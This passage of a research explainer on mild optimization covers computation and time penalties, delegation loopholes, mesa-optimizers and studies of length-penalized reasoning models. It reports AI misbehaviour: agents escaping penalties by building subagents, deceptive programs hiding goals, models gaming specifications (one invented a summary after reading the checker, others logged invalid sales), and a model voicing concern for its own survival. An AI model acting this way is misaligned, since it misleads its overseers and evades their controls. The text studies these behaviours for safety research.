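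Qin and Zhang use *arithmetic coding* when the decoder has to reproduce a text exactly. If the system gives the text probability $p$, the message takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. When many outputs would be acceptable, they use *seed coding*. A language model's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same output. The encoder tries up to $N$ seeds and sends the number of one whose output passes, which takes $\log_2 N$ bits (rounded up). If no seed works, the encoder uses arithmetic coding instead. One extra bit indicates which method was used.

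They tested the measure on reversed text, chess, proteins, question answering and short stories, with two separate experiments on proteins:

| Target | What the system gains | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text with every line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Moves from 100 human chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
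| Hidden parts of 100 protein sequences | A related protein as a template | 200.65 per sequence | 116.80 per sequence |
| Any protein that a checker assigns to the right family | Feedback on missing features | 402.99 per sequence | 27.58 per sequence |
| Answers to 100 questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |
| The plots of 64 short stories | 64 candidate summaries to choose from, up from 1 | 292.1 per story | 127.5 per story |

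The top row also shows many bits saved with little computation. Qin and Zhang's text was about a megabyte long, so the reversing tool saved some 2.2 million bits, and reversing a line takes almost no computation.

Codelength can show progress that a success rate would not. A system that succeeds with probability $2^{-100}$ and one that succeeds with probability $2^{-10}$ would both fail nearly every test, but their codelengths differ by 90 bits.

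The meaning and size of these savings depend on how each experiment was set up, though. In the chess experiment, the system had to reproduce the moves people played, so a shorter code means better prediction, not better chess. In the second protein experiment, feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. Each success takes only about six bits (five for one of 32 seeds and one to indicate the method), so the averages imply that each failure took over a thousand. Most of the 375 bits saved therefore come from how long the fallback code is. Codelength also depends on how strict the test is. When Qin and Zhang tightened the standard for stories from keeping the same characters to keeping the conflict, events and ending as well, the codelength rose at every step. They used small models and present the results as exploratory.

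Qin and Zhang's experiment with summaries gives several points on a cost curve. Going from one candidate summary to two saved 53 bits per story, while going from 32 to 64 saved only 10. They conclude that a single number can't describe a system whose ability changes with its budget.

They also show that the measure breaks down without a limit on computation. Suppose the task is to write any program that passes a public set of tests. A decoder with unlimited time can try seed 1, seed 2 and so on until an output passes, so it needs no message. Every system that could produce a working program then gets a perfect score of zero bits, and the measure doesn't distinguish a brilliant programmer from one that writes code at random. This is the exhaustive-search problem again, and it affects tasks where the decoder can check its own answer. Unlimited time wouldn't help the decoder reproduce one particular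 chess game, because it would have no way to identify the right one. Qin and Zhang argue that program length needs a limit too, since otherwise a designer could write much of the answer into the program.

### Efficiency and mildness

Ratios are still appealing when the resource costs money. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a measure of intelligence that adjusts an agent's success at its goals for the computation it uses. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) instead divides a system's power consumption by its intelligence score, so lower is better. The score is a weighted sum of the system's performance on a list of tasks.

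Perrier derives a minimum for this ratio from Landauer's principle, but the derivation assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, such as erasing a bit. Perrier argues for this assumption on the grounds that planning means merging or overwriting possible histories, but acknowledges that it's unclear how generally the link between irreversible computation and intelligence holds. The bound also contains an unknown constant for how much intelligence each operation yields, so it can't give a wattage until someone measures that constant.

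In Perrier's main example, the same algorithm runs on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a *neuromorphic* chip, whose circuits work only when a signal arrives, somewhat like neurons. Perrier expects the ratio to improve with each change of hardware, even though the algorithm could give the same answers on all three. The paper doesn't measure this improvement.

Efficiency, the ratio of optimization power to computation, is useful to someone paying for electricity. But it can't be a target for mildness, because it improves whenever an agent achieves the same optimization power with less computation. A thief who reads a password off a sticky note is far more efficient than one who guesses it, but both get into the same account.

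Asking for *low* efficiency doesn't work either, because an agent can lower its ratio by running pointless calculations alongside an extreme plan. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals, because something counts as a resource only if the agent could use it for another goal. An agent with a single goal and computation to spare would lose nothing by wasting it. The AI that builds a Dyson sphere to check on a vaporized coin would have a very low ratio, because it would use the output of a star to achieve less than one bit of optimization.

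Holding the ratio steady doesn't limit an agent's power either. If the mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations learns to get 80 bits from two trillion, its efficiency stays the same, but it goes from reaching the best one in a trillion possible outcomes to reaching the best one in a trillion trillion.

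## Does charging an agent for computation make it milder?

A ratio of bits to computation can't limit how much an agent optimizes, but a designer could instead subtract a charge for computation from the agent's score. The agent may find a better plan by thinking longer, but once the likely improvement in score is smaller than the charge for finding it, the agent should settle for the plan it has.

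Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, develops this idea for *embedded* agents, which are part of the world they act on. Such an agent's thinking is a physical process on a chip, so its utility function can penalize that process as it can anything else in the world. Animals already face a similar penalty for thinking, because brains use energy. Kinniment mentions experiments in which people trade off mental effort against physical pain.

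### The ticket machine

Kinniment's example is an imaginary slot machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs $c$ and shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the highest, for a payoff equal to its number.

Suppose the best ticket so far shows $b$. The next one beats it with probability $1-b$, and when it does, it beats it by $(1-b)/2$ on average. Another ticket is therefore worth buying only if

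$$\frac{(1-b)^2}{2} > c,$$

and the player should cash out as soon as $b$ is above $1 - \sqrt{2c}$. It's enough to look one ticket ahead. The expected gain from a ticket only shrinks as $b$ rises, so if the next ticket isn't worth its price, no longer series of tickets is either.

At a price of 0.0002, the player stops at the first ticket above 0.98. One ticket in 50 is that good, so the player buys 50 tickets on average and exerts at least 5.6 bits of optimization power. If tickets were free, the player would keep buying until one showed exactly 1. If tickets cost more than 0.5, not even the first would be worth buying.

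The designer doesn't have to get the price exactly right. Dividing it by four halves the fraction of tickets the player accepts, which adds one bit of optimization power. A price ten times too low makes the player only about 1.7 bits stronger.

Kinniment stresses that the player still maximizes expected payoff and is mild because it is charged for searching. This might be an advantage over satisficing. Armstrong warned that a satisficer may be willing to turn itself into a maximizer, but the player already is one and has no obvious reason to change how it decides.

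The stopping rule also works on real systems. In the 1970s the economist Martin Weitzman solved a more general version of the problem, in which a player pays to open boxes with unknown prizes. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies his rule to language models. The usual blind search draws a fixed number of answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper instead treats generating each answer as paying to open a box. The quality of the answers to a prompt isn't known in advance, so the program estimates the stopping threshold from the answers it has generated so far, deliberately on the high side, and stops when the best answer's score passes it.

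On two standard datasets, this gave the same reward as a fixed number of answers, with 15–35% fewer answers on average. A fixed number is wasteful because some prompts produce a good answer early. The same is true of the tickets. At a price of 0.0002, a player who has to choose the number of tickets beforehand does best with about 70, whereas a player who uses the stopping rule buys only 50 on average and ends with a slightly better ticket.

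This result is less encouraging as evidence about mildness. Kalayci and colleagues saved computation, as they intended. But the chosen answers scored as highly as before, so there is no sign that the system optimized its reward any less strongly.

### The slope of the cost curve

Buying tickets is blind search, so a ticket in the top fraction $q$ takes $1/q$ purchases on average. The winning ticket then averages $1 - q/2$, and the expected payoff after costs is

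$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{c}{q},$$

which is highest at $q = \sqrt{2c}$, the same answer as before.

Now keep the tickets and the price the same, and change only how the agent finds a good one. Suppose it has a method that costs $c$ per *bit*, much as merge sort needs roughly one comparison per bit. The payoff becomes

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - c\log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 2c/\ln 2$. At $c = 0.0002$, $q$ is about 0.00058, and the agent exerts 10.8 bits, nearly twice as many as the blind searcher, while using about a fifth as much computation.

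Finally, suppose a single step finds the highest ticket of all, like the hand that finds the longest straw in an upright bundle. The agent pays $c$ once and takes the top ticket. If the tickets show twelve decimal places, that is about 40 bits. The methods respond very differently to the price:

| Price $c$ | Blind search | A fixed cost per bit | One step to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.3 bits | 4.1 bits | 40 bits |
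| 0.0002 | 5.6 bits | 10.8 bits | 40 bits |
| 0.000002 | 9.0 bits | 17.4 bits | 40 bits |

No price makes the agent in the last column mild. It takes the top ticket if the step costs less than 1 and does nothing if the step costs more.

In general, let $V(k)$ be the value to the agent of reaching $k$ bits, $C(k)$ the computation this takes, and $\lambda$ the price of a unit of computation. An agent that can choose any $k$ stops where

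$$V'(k) = \lambda\, C'(k),$$

that is, where the next bit starts to cost more than it is worth. Under blind search, every bit costs twice as much as the one before, so the agent soon reaches that point. Mildness comes from the steepness of the cost curve, and where the curve is flat the penalty doesn't limit the agent at all.

The effect of the charge also depends on how much further bits are worth. No ticket is worth more than 1, so each extra bit is worth half as much as the last. Suppose instead that half of the tickets pay 2, a quarter pay 4, an eighth pay 8, and so on without end. The average payoff is then infinite, and so is the expected gain from buying one more ticket, however good the best one so far is. Even a blind searcher would never stop, whatever the price. A proxy objective could look somewhat like this if a few rare exploits scored far higher than any honest work could.

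A designer can limit the value side by capping the utility function, but has much less control over the cost curve, which depends on what the agent knows about the problem. A more capable agent usually knows more shortcuts, so knowing that a charge keeps a weak agent at 5.6 bits doesn't help much in predicting where a stronger one will stop. The curve can also change after the designer has set the charge, if someone finds a better algorithm.

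So far the penalty has covered only the computation an agent uses to choose a plan. Kinniment expects that a real penalty would also cover the computation used to carry the plan out, because the two are hard to separate. Such a penalty would favor simple plans as well as short deliberation. Simple plans aren't necessarily bad, but a penalty large enough to make the agent mild might also rule out any plan that does the job properly. Kinniment suggests designing systems so that carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan.

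A general charge might also lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent with a series of puzzles that get steadily harder. Eventually, the charge for further computation exceeds any reward the remaining puzzles could earn. The agent then does best by using as little computation as possible, and one way to do that is to shut down. If the puzzles are hard enough or the charge is high enough, it might shut down without trying any.

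### Delegation

An agent's cost curve can also be flat because something else does the computing. Arbital's entry on mild optimization says that a sufficiently advanced human eventually gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, since this takes only limited effort. An AI charged for its own computation can likewise build a second AI that optimizes as hard as possible, and be charged only for building it. The entry says this should not count as mild, however little effort the first AI uses. Building a second AI that is itself mild might be acceptable.

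Suppose the ticket player can build a helper that finds the top ticket, and isn't charged for the helper's computation. At a price of 0.0002 per ticket, searching alone leaves the player with 0.98 on average after costs. Using the helper leaves 1 minus the cost of building it, so the helper is better if it costs less to build than the price of 100 tickets. Raising the price to 0.02 lowers that limit to 10 tickets. A high price can therefore deter an agent from building an elaborate helper, but it does little to stop the agent from using one that already exists. A chess program charged for every position it examines could send its position to Stockfish on another computer and be charged for only a step or two.

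The line between ordinary tool use and delegation is unclear. Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces one part of the world toward a particular temperature, so an agent that installs one has added some optimization to its surroundings. A charge for computation can also fail to favor milder choices within the agent itself. Once the agent has ranked its options, taking the first is as easy as picking one at random from the top ten.

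The obvious solution is to penalize the agent for its helpers' computation as well. A commenter on Kinniment's post noted that an agent that wants to think efficiently doesn't necessarily want its "children" to do so. Kinniment agrees that this is hard to fix. The penalty would have to cover computation by delegates and successors without also covering all the thinking that people will do in the future. If the agent emails a question to an engineer, who then runs simulations for a week, the designer has to decide whether those simulations count as the agent's computation.

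### Can mildness protect the penalty?

Kinniment assumes that any penalty people write down will have loopholes of this kind, but argues that even a poor penalty may make the agent less likely to use them. At the first step the agent hasn't delegated anything yet, so the penalty still applies to its thinking. This makes the agent mild. It takes the first action that is good enough and searches less hard for flaws in the penalty. If many ordinary actions are good enough and few of them involve delegation, it will probably take one that doesn't.

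Suppose that 2% of actions are good enough and that one action in a million is an escape, meaning that it lets the agent avoid the charge. An agent that tries actions at random and takes the first one that is good enough has about a 1-in-20,000 chance of choosing an escape. If a higher charge makes 20% of actions good enough, the chance falls to 1 in 200,000. An agent that compared every action before choosing would take an escape if one scored highest.

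The mildness depends on the penalty, however, so an agent that escapes the penalty completely returns to full maximization at the next step. Kinniment acknowledges that if the chance of escape is the same at every step, the probability that the agent has escaped tends to 1 over time. If that chance is 1 in 20,000, the probability is about 0.5% after 100 steps, 39% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 100,000. The designer would need a much smaller chance per step, a limit on the number of steps, or some other safeguard.

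The chance of finding a loophole may not stay the same either. An agent that moves part of its computation elsewhere is penalized less for thinking, so it searches harder and is more likely to find the next loophole. Kinniment warns that this feedback could make an agent switch suddenly from satisficing to maximizing, which would be hard to predict when someone adjusts the penalty.

A more basic weakness is that the argument relies on blind search, this time among actions. Even if escapes are very rare among all possible actions, they may be among the first that a knowledgeable agent considers. A software agent that already runs programs and calls other models doesn't have to discover delegation by chance. The protection is therefore strongest for agents that would have had trouble finding an escape anyway. Kinniment didn't expect a straightforward version of the penalty to produce stable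 mildness in real agents, but was weakly to moderately positive about the general direction.

### Charging for time

In 2019 Linda Linsefors proposed a penalty that delegation can't avoid so easily. It charges for physical time. The agent maximizes

$$U(T) - \lambda T,$$

where $T$ is the time at which it finishes, $U(T)$ is the utility of the state of the world at that moment, and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of time. The agent chooses $T$ as part of its plan. Linsefors leaves this choice to the agent because the designers don't know in advance when further work will stop paying off.

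The utility function must have a highest value $U_{\max}$ and a lowest value $U_{\min}$. An agent that stops immediately gets at least $U_{\min}$, while one that works until $T$ gets at most $U_{\max} - \lambda T$. So the agent never chooses a $T$ longer than

$$T_{\max} = \frac{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

If utility runs from 0 to 1 and each hour of computation subtracts 0.01, the agent works for at most 100 hours. It will usually stop much sooner. Suppose it has to paint a car pink, and the chance that the car is still unpainted halves every hour. The agent then does best to stop after about 6.1 hours, when its chance of success is 98.6%. Without the charge, it would have a reason to keep working to raise that chance to 99.99%.

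Linsefors prefers time to clock ticks or computing operations because it covers both working out a plan and carrying it out, which should leave fewer loopholes. Time still counts when the agent hands work to a helper. The world can change in so many ways that an agent's impact on it is very hard to measure without relying on human values, whereas time is a single quantity that doesn't depend on anybody's values.

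One commenter objected that the agent still has to find the best combination of plan and finishing time, which is as much a maximization as before. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about any charge for deliberation, since utility minus a cost is a new utility function to maximize. But Linsefors starts the clock when the optimization starts, so planning uses up time too. Whether this makes the agent search less depends on how much control it has over its own search, which the formula doesn't specify.

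Charging an agent for time limits how long it works, but it also rewards haste, and a short plan can be far more extreme than a long one. Another commenter imagined an agent that has to get a widget made. Ordering the parts in the normal way would take a few weeks. The agent could get the widget sooner by taking over some nuclear weapons and holding the world to ransom, so that everyone at the widget factory worked without a break. It would have no reason to care if the workers then died of exhaustion.

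Blind search also takes little physical time if the agent has enough machines. Ortega and colleagues note that an agent looking for any good-enough option can inspect many in parallel. At one draw per second per machine, a 20-bit target takes a single machine about 12 days on average, but a million machines can reach it in a second or two. So each extra bit can take almost no extra time, and a charge for time gives the agent a reason to acquire more machines.

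Helpers also remain a problem, because they can outlast $T$. A commenter described the general weakness of such schemes as "Create a subagent and turn yourself off". A powerful enough helper can reach the goal very quickly, so the agent can choose a very small $T$. Nothing that happens after $T$ affects the score, so the agent has no reason to make sure the helper stops.

Linsefors had seen part of this problem. A strong optimizer that has passed its finishing time has no goal left, and it's unclear what it would do. If it isn't certain that the finishing time has come, it will keep acting on the possibility that it hasn't, and behave more strangely as that possibility becomes less likely. Linsefors therefore suggests adding a reward for being switched off at $T$. The agent would count as off if a person who saw the state of the world at $T$ would agree that the agent, its helpers and its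 successors had all stopped. The same person could judge whether the world was in significantly more danger than before.

With this addition, much of the safety depends on the imagined judge, as one commenter complained, and the judge may miss harm that hasn't happened yet. Another commenter thought the deadline might help, since fooling the judge could take more time and effort than being honest. That commenter saw the penalty as a useful extra precaution alongside a measure of impact, which seems fair. A time limit reduces what an agent can do if it works alone on a fixed machine with no fast, drastic options, but it does much less to restrain an agent that can recruit help.

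### Paying while deciding and being selected for low cost

The ticket player knows the price and considers it before every purchase. Developers more often apply a penalty for computation during training. They score a program on its results minus the computation it used, then adjust it to raise the score. Kinniment gives Alex Graves's *adaptive computation time* as a simple way to implement a penalty. At each step, Graves's neural network outputs a probability of continuing to compute, and training penalizes it for the time it takes. The trained network may stop early, but it doesn't need to have a goal of saving computation or any representation of the penalty.

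Russell and Subramanian make a similar distinction between *metalevel rationality* and bounded optimality. A metalevel rational agent works out which computations are worth doing before each decision, whereas a bounded-optimal agent's program may never evaluate computational cost. They prefer bounded optimality, partly because the program is what designers control.

For mildness the difference is important, because selection compares programs with different cost curves. Imagine that a training process has found three programs for the ticket task:

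| Program | Score at 0.0002 per step | Score at 0.002 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Buys tickets until one is above 0.9 | 0.948 | 0.93 |
| Buys tickets until one is above 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Finds the top ticket in five steps | 0.999 | 0.99 |

At the higher price, the milder of the two blind searchers outscores the stronger one, just as a higher price would make a single blind searcher stop earlier. But the program with the shortcut scores highest at both prices, and its lead over the runner-up grows from 0.019 to 0.06. A charge during training therefore favors programs with flat cost curves, while a charge on an agent as it decides makes it mild only if its cost curve is steep. The score also leaves out the computation that training used to find the shortcut.

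*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) has a simple model of how a system divides its optimization between training, which tunes rules of thumb, and search while the trained program runs. The paper calls a trained program that searches a *mesa-optimizer*. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits of optimization and the program has to cope with $N$ situations that each need a different policy. If the program adds $x$ bits by searching, and training has to spend $f(x)$ bits to produce a program that can search that well, then the total for each situation is

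$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Training has to divide its tuning among all the situations, while a program that searches can use all $x$ bits on the situation it is in.

For example, let $P$ be 1,000 bits and $N$ be 10, and let each bit of search take 5 bits of training. Tuning alone gives 100 bits per situation. Each bit of search adds one bit per situation and reduces the tuning by half a bit, so the best program uses only search and gets 200 bits. If running time is then charged at more than half a bit for each bit of search, search is no longer worthwhile, and training goes back to producing rules of thumb, which give 100 bits. This halves the optimization power, but a developer can get back to 200 bits by training twice as much, and the program will still not search when it runs. The paper describes its model as a toy with questionable simplifications, but the chess network that learned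 from Stockfish's estimates shows that such a shift is possible, since it plays very strongly without searching ahead.

The paper calls a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword" because it makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but makes those that do appear more likely to pursue a convenient proxy. Working out what would serve the designers' real objective takes time at every decision, and a program saves that time if training has given it a proxy to pursue directly. Human evolution had a similar result. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain. In this case, selecting for less computation encourages the mismatch between the proxy and the real objective that makes designers want mild agents.

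*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more optimistic about selection for speed, but for a different reason. It considers programs that behave well during training only because this serves some hidden goal. One such program has a very simple goal, but in every training episode it has to work out what the training process rewards and why pursuing that serves its goal, which takes time. A program that directly pursues a proxy for the training objective skips this reasoning, so a strong enough preference for speed favors it, even though storing the proxy makes it slightly more complicated.

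If the argument is right, penalizing computation during training could be valuable. But in the post's outline of these programs, the honest program and the deceptive ones all use the same search routine, which tries candidate actions and keeps the best. Selection for speed affects which goal the winning program pursues, but the program still pursues that goal as hard as it can.

The post proposes starting training with very little computation per action and adding more only if the system can't do the task well. This aims for an efficient program, the fastest one that performs well. The post also notes that the pressure toward speed may disappear if a program can carry memories between training episodes, because it can then work something out once and reuse the result in every later episode.

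## What happens when real AI systems are made to spend less?

Developers already penalize language models for using computation during training, mostly because long answers are expensive. A *reasoning model* writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Every token requires computation, so the number of tokens is a convenient but rough measure of how much computation the model does on a question.

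Experiments on these models could test whether they still succeed when they use less computation and whether they pursue their tasks more mildly, but most of the studies measure only success. A model that gets the same exam answers with half as many tokens uses less computation but doesn't pursue the task any more mildly.

### Charging for reasoning tokens

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. For a math problem, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer then gets the same reward whether it uses 50 tokens or 2,000, so nothing in the training discourages long answers.

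Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, added a charge for length. A wrong answer still earns 0, and a correct answer of $L$ tokens earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mu}{s}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the length penalty. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.9. An answer one standard deviation shorter gets about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.85. Because the formula compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, the penalty is no larger for a hard problem that needs a long chain of thought than for an easy one.

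With the penalty at this level, even the longest correct answer earns at least 0.8, so a model can't increase its reward by giving up more than a fifth of its correct answers to save tokens. Arora and Zanette designed the penalty to preserve accuracy. They also prove that, in an idealized setting where the model can learn any behavior and can produce a correct answer to every question, the model with the highest penalized reward still answers every question correctly.

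The experiments used two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 3,200 math problems, and about 20 hours of training shifted it toward the answers with the highest rewards. On MATH, a standard problem set, a length penalty of 0.1 cut the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered its accuracy by 1%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a penalty of 0.2 cut its answers from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered its accuracy by 2%.

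The length penalty caused only part of the shortening, because answers also got shorter when the penalty was zero. Compared with training at zero penalty, a penalty of 0.2 reduced token use by 22% on AIME and 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. So the reduction was largest on questions where the extra tokens had helped least. When Arora and Zanette asked the original model "How much is 1+1?", it reasoned for more than a page, while one of their trained models needed only a few tokens. Accuracy fell further at 0.4, the highest penalty they tried, probably because answers shortened too quickly during training for the model to adapt.

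An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a correct answer represents about 10 bits of optimization power relative to random guessing, whether the model used 9,000 tokens or 14,000. By that measure, the penalty cut computation by more than a third and reduced optimization power very little.

The price on paper may also differ from the one that training applies. Many training programs rescale the rewards for each question by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose all the answers to a question are correct, with rewards spread evenly from $1-\alpha$ to 1. The mean is $1 - \alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer gets a rescaled reward of

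$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ cancels out, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.05 would not change the pressure toward shorter answers on such questions. When Arora and Zanette tried this rescaling, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

A user may want to choose the amount of reasoning for each question. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to each problem and used the reward

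$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n^*$ is the requested number of tokens and $n$ is the number the model used. They set $\alpha$ to 0.0003, so an answer 1,000 tokens away from the request loses 0.3. This penalizes stopping early as much as running over. They then trained a second version with a maximum in place of a target. In that version a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns $\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5$, with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 counting as 1.

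On math problems, the average length came within about 3% of the request. Each doubling of the token budget raised accuracy by about the same amount. The version with exact targets scored about 1% below the same model trained without them. The version with a maximum length lost no accuracy on average, and it often needed half as many tokens as the exact-target version.

Aggarwal and Welleck's comparison of L1 with an older method, S1, is more direct evidence on whether a limit keeps a model weak. S1 cuts the chain of thought off when it reaches the limit, or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1. Its accuracy also depended less on the budget. The slope of accuracy against the logarithm of length was 0.24 for L1 and 0.37 for S1, so halving the tokens lowered L1's accuracy by about a third less. Training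 with a length penalty had reduced this dependence, as selection for programs that use little compute should. Anyone relying on a 1,000-token limit to keep the model weak would have found it much stronger after the training.

The South Korean company Naver used this method on its own model, HyperCLOVA X THINK. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with exact token targets and then about 100 steps with maximums, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

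Later work suggests that much of the lost accuracy in such experiments came from the training methods. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest length penalty, which cuts an answer off at a limit, and improved the reinforcement learning around it. This reduced output length by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than all the earlier methods compared. The paper concludes that the earlier accuracy losses came from poor optimization during training, not from the lack of a more sophisticated penalty. A drop in performance under a length penalty is therefore not necessarily a sign of mildness, since better training removed it here.

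On some tasks, penalizing length even raises success. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tested this on Flawed Fictions, a set of yes-or-no questions about stories. The researchers subtracted up to half a point from the reward for length and gave no reward to answers that hit the length limit. The model became more accurate and more concise. The researchers expected such a penalty to be harder to balance on long writing tasks, which require length.

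A badly designed token penalty can make a model give up. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem if it thinks for 3,000 tokens, and each token reduces the reward by 0.0003 whether the answer is right or wrong. Thinking then gains 0.1 on average but loses 0.9 in penalties, so the model does better by guessing immediately. Kinniment's puzzle-solving agent, which switches itself off when the puzzles get too hard, has the same incentive. Penalizing tokens only when the answer is correct removes this incentive, because a failed attempt then earns zero at any length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* notes that this design made training more stable in earlier experiments, but that nobody had explained exactly why it resists collapse.

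Even this design may need adjusting. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a model whose developers limited the bonus for short correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. Other developers adjust the penalty for length during training according to the model's accuracy. Both methods are meant to save tokens without weakening the model.

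None of these results is evidence of mild conduct, because the tasks can't be overdone. An agent that has to paint one car pink could paint far more than one, but a model solving a math problem whose answer is a number between 0 and 999 can only find that number or fail.

### Longer reasoning and worse aim

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to reason for longer. One task is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The answer is two, but the question also includes an irrelevant probability about the fruits' varieties. Such details were more likely to distract Claude models when they reasoned for longer. On questions about AI risks, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival after longer reasoning.

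The researchers built these tasks to find cases where extra reasoning hurts, so the results show that it can happen, not how often. They were following earlier work on model size, in which larger models sometimes learned to imitate bad patterns or rely on misleading clues. Limiting reasoning on tasks like these would make a model more accurate, and so better at what its users want, but the model could still pursue a proxy objective as hard as before.

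The way in which a model fails matters too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and divide its error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from run to run, and *variance* is the part that changes. For squared errors, their measure of incoherence is

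$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

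Hägele and colleagues found that failures became less coherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they don't expect larger models alone to eliminate the problem.

This result concerns the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise while the total error falls. If longer reasoning cuts the squared bias from 8 to 1 and the variance from 2 to 1, the total error drops from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The model is much more accurate, though its remaining errors are less predictable.

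Mildness is meant to prevent systematic failures, although incoherent ones can also do harm. A coding agent that loosens a power grid's safety thresholds in every run pushes the grid toward one particular state. An agent whose mistakes differ each time spreads its effects over many states and exerts little optimization power toward any one of them. If the pattern also held under a cap on reasoning, the remaining failures would be more systematic, which is the kind that makes strong optimizers dangerous. But a cap might not have this effect, because hard questions may both lengthen a model's reasoning and scatter its answers. Cutting the reasoning short would then leave the answers scattered.

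### Conduct at different effort settings

Many current models let users set the reasoning effort, so researchers can vary the computation while keeping the model and the task the same. If less computation makes an agent milder, a model should take fewer liberties at low effort than at high effort.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, ran the most direct test of this kind. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the developers' or users' measure by doing something they didn't intend. The paper tests for it in eight settings. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In another, the model works as a customer service agent and should give every customer a link for rating the conversation.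 The researchers check whether it leaves the link out more often when the customer has been hostile.

In a data-entry setting, one task has an empty description file, and a program checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high effort in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For three of the models, low effort meant a budget of 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000, while the other three used the developers' "low" and "high" settings. All six gamed their tasks more often at high effort. The effect was largest in OpenAI's models, and the error bars for low and high effort overlapped in three of the six.

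If effort made no difference and each model was equally likely to lean either way, all six would lean toward more gaming at high effort about once in 64 times. A small real effect is therefore fairly plausible, although the results aren't fully independent because the models faced the same eight settings. The researchers call the effect weakly positive.

The results also varied a lot around the averages. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort meant *less* gaming. With more effort, the Claude models logged invalid sales less often, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro logged them more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered that more reasoning might give a model the chance to reconsider if gaming is a kind of reflex, but might make gaming easier if it takes deliberate planning. Both may happen, depending on the model and the task.

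The researchers also ran the two Claude models with no reasoning, and the models' gaming rates were the highest of any setting, or tied for the highest. So for these models, the rate fell or stayed the same between no reasoning and a little, then rose at high effort. A designer who kept cutting reasoning until there was none, hoping to reduce gaming, would have ended up with at least as much gaming as at the start.

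Some of the increase in gaming at high effort may reflect skill. In the two programming settings, one of the tests expects a wrong output, and the model counts as gaming if its program passes every test, including the faulty one. That takes some programming ability as well as a willingness to exploit the fault, so extra reasoning could raise the rate by making the model a better programmer. The researchers tried to choose exploits that need little ability, which reduces this problem.

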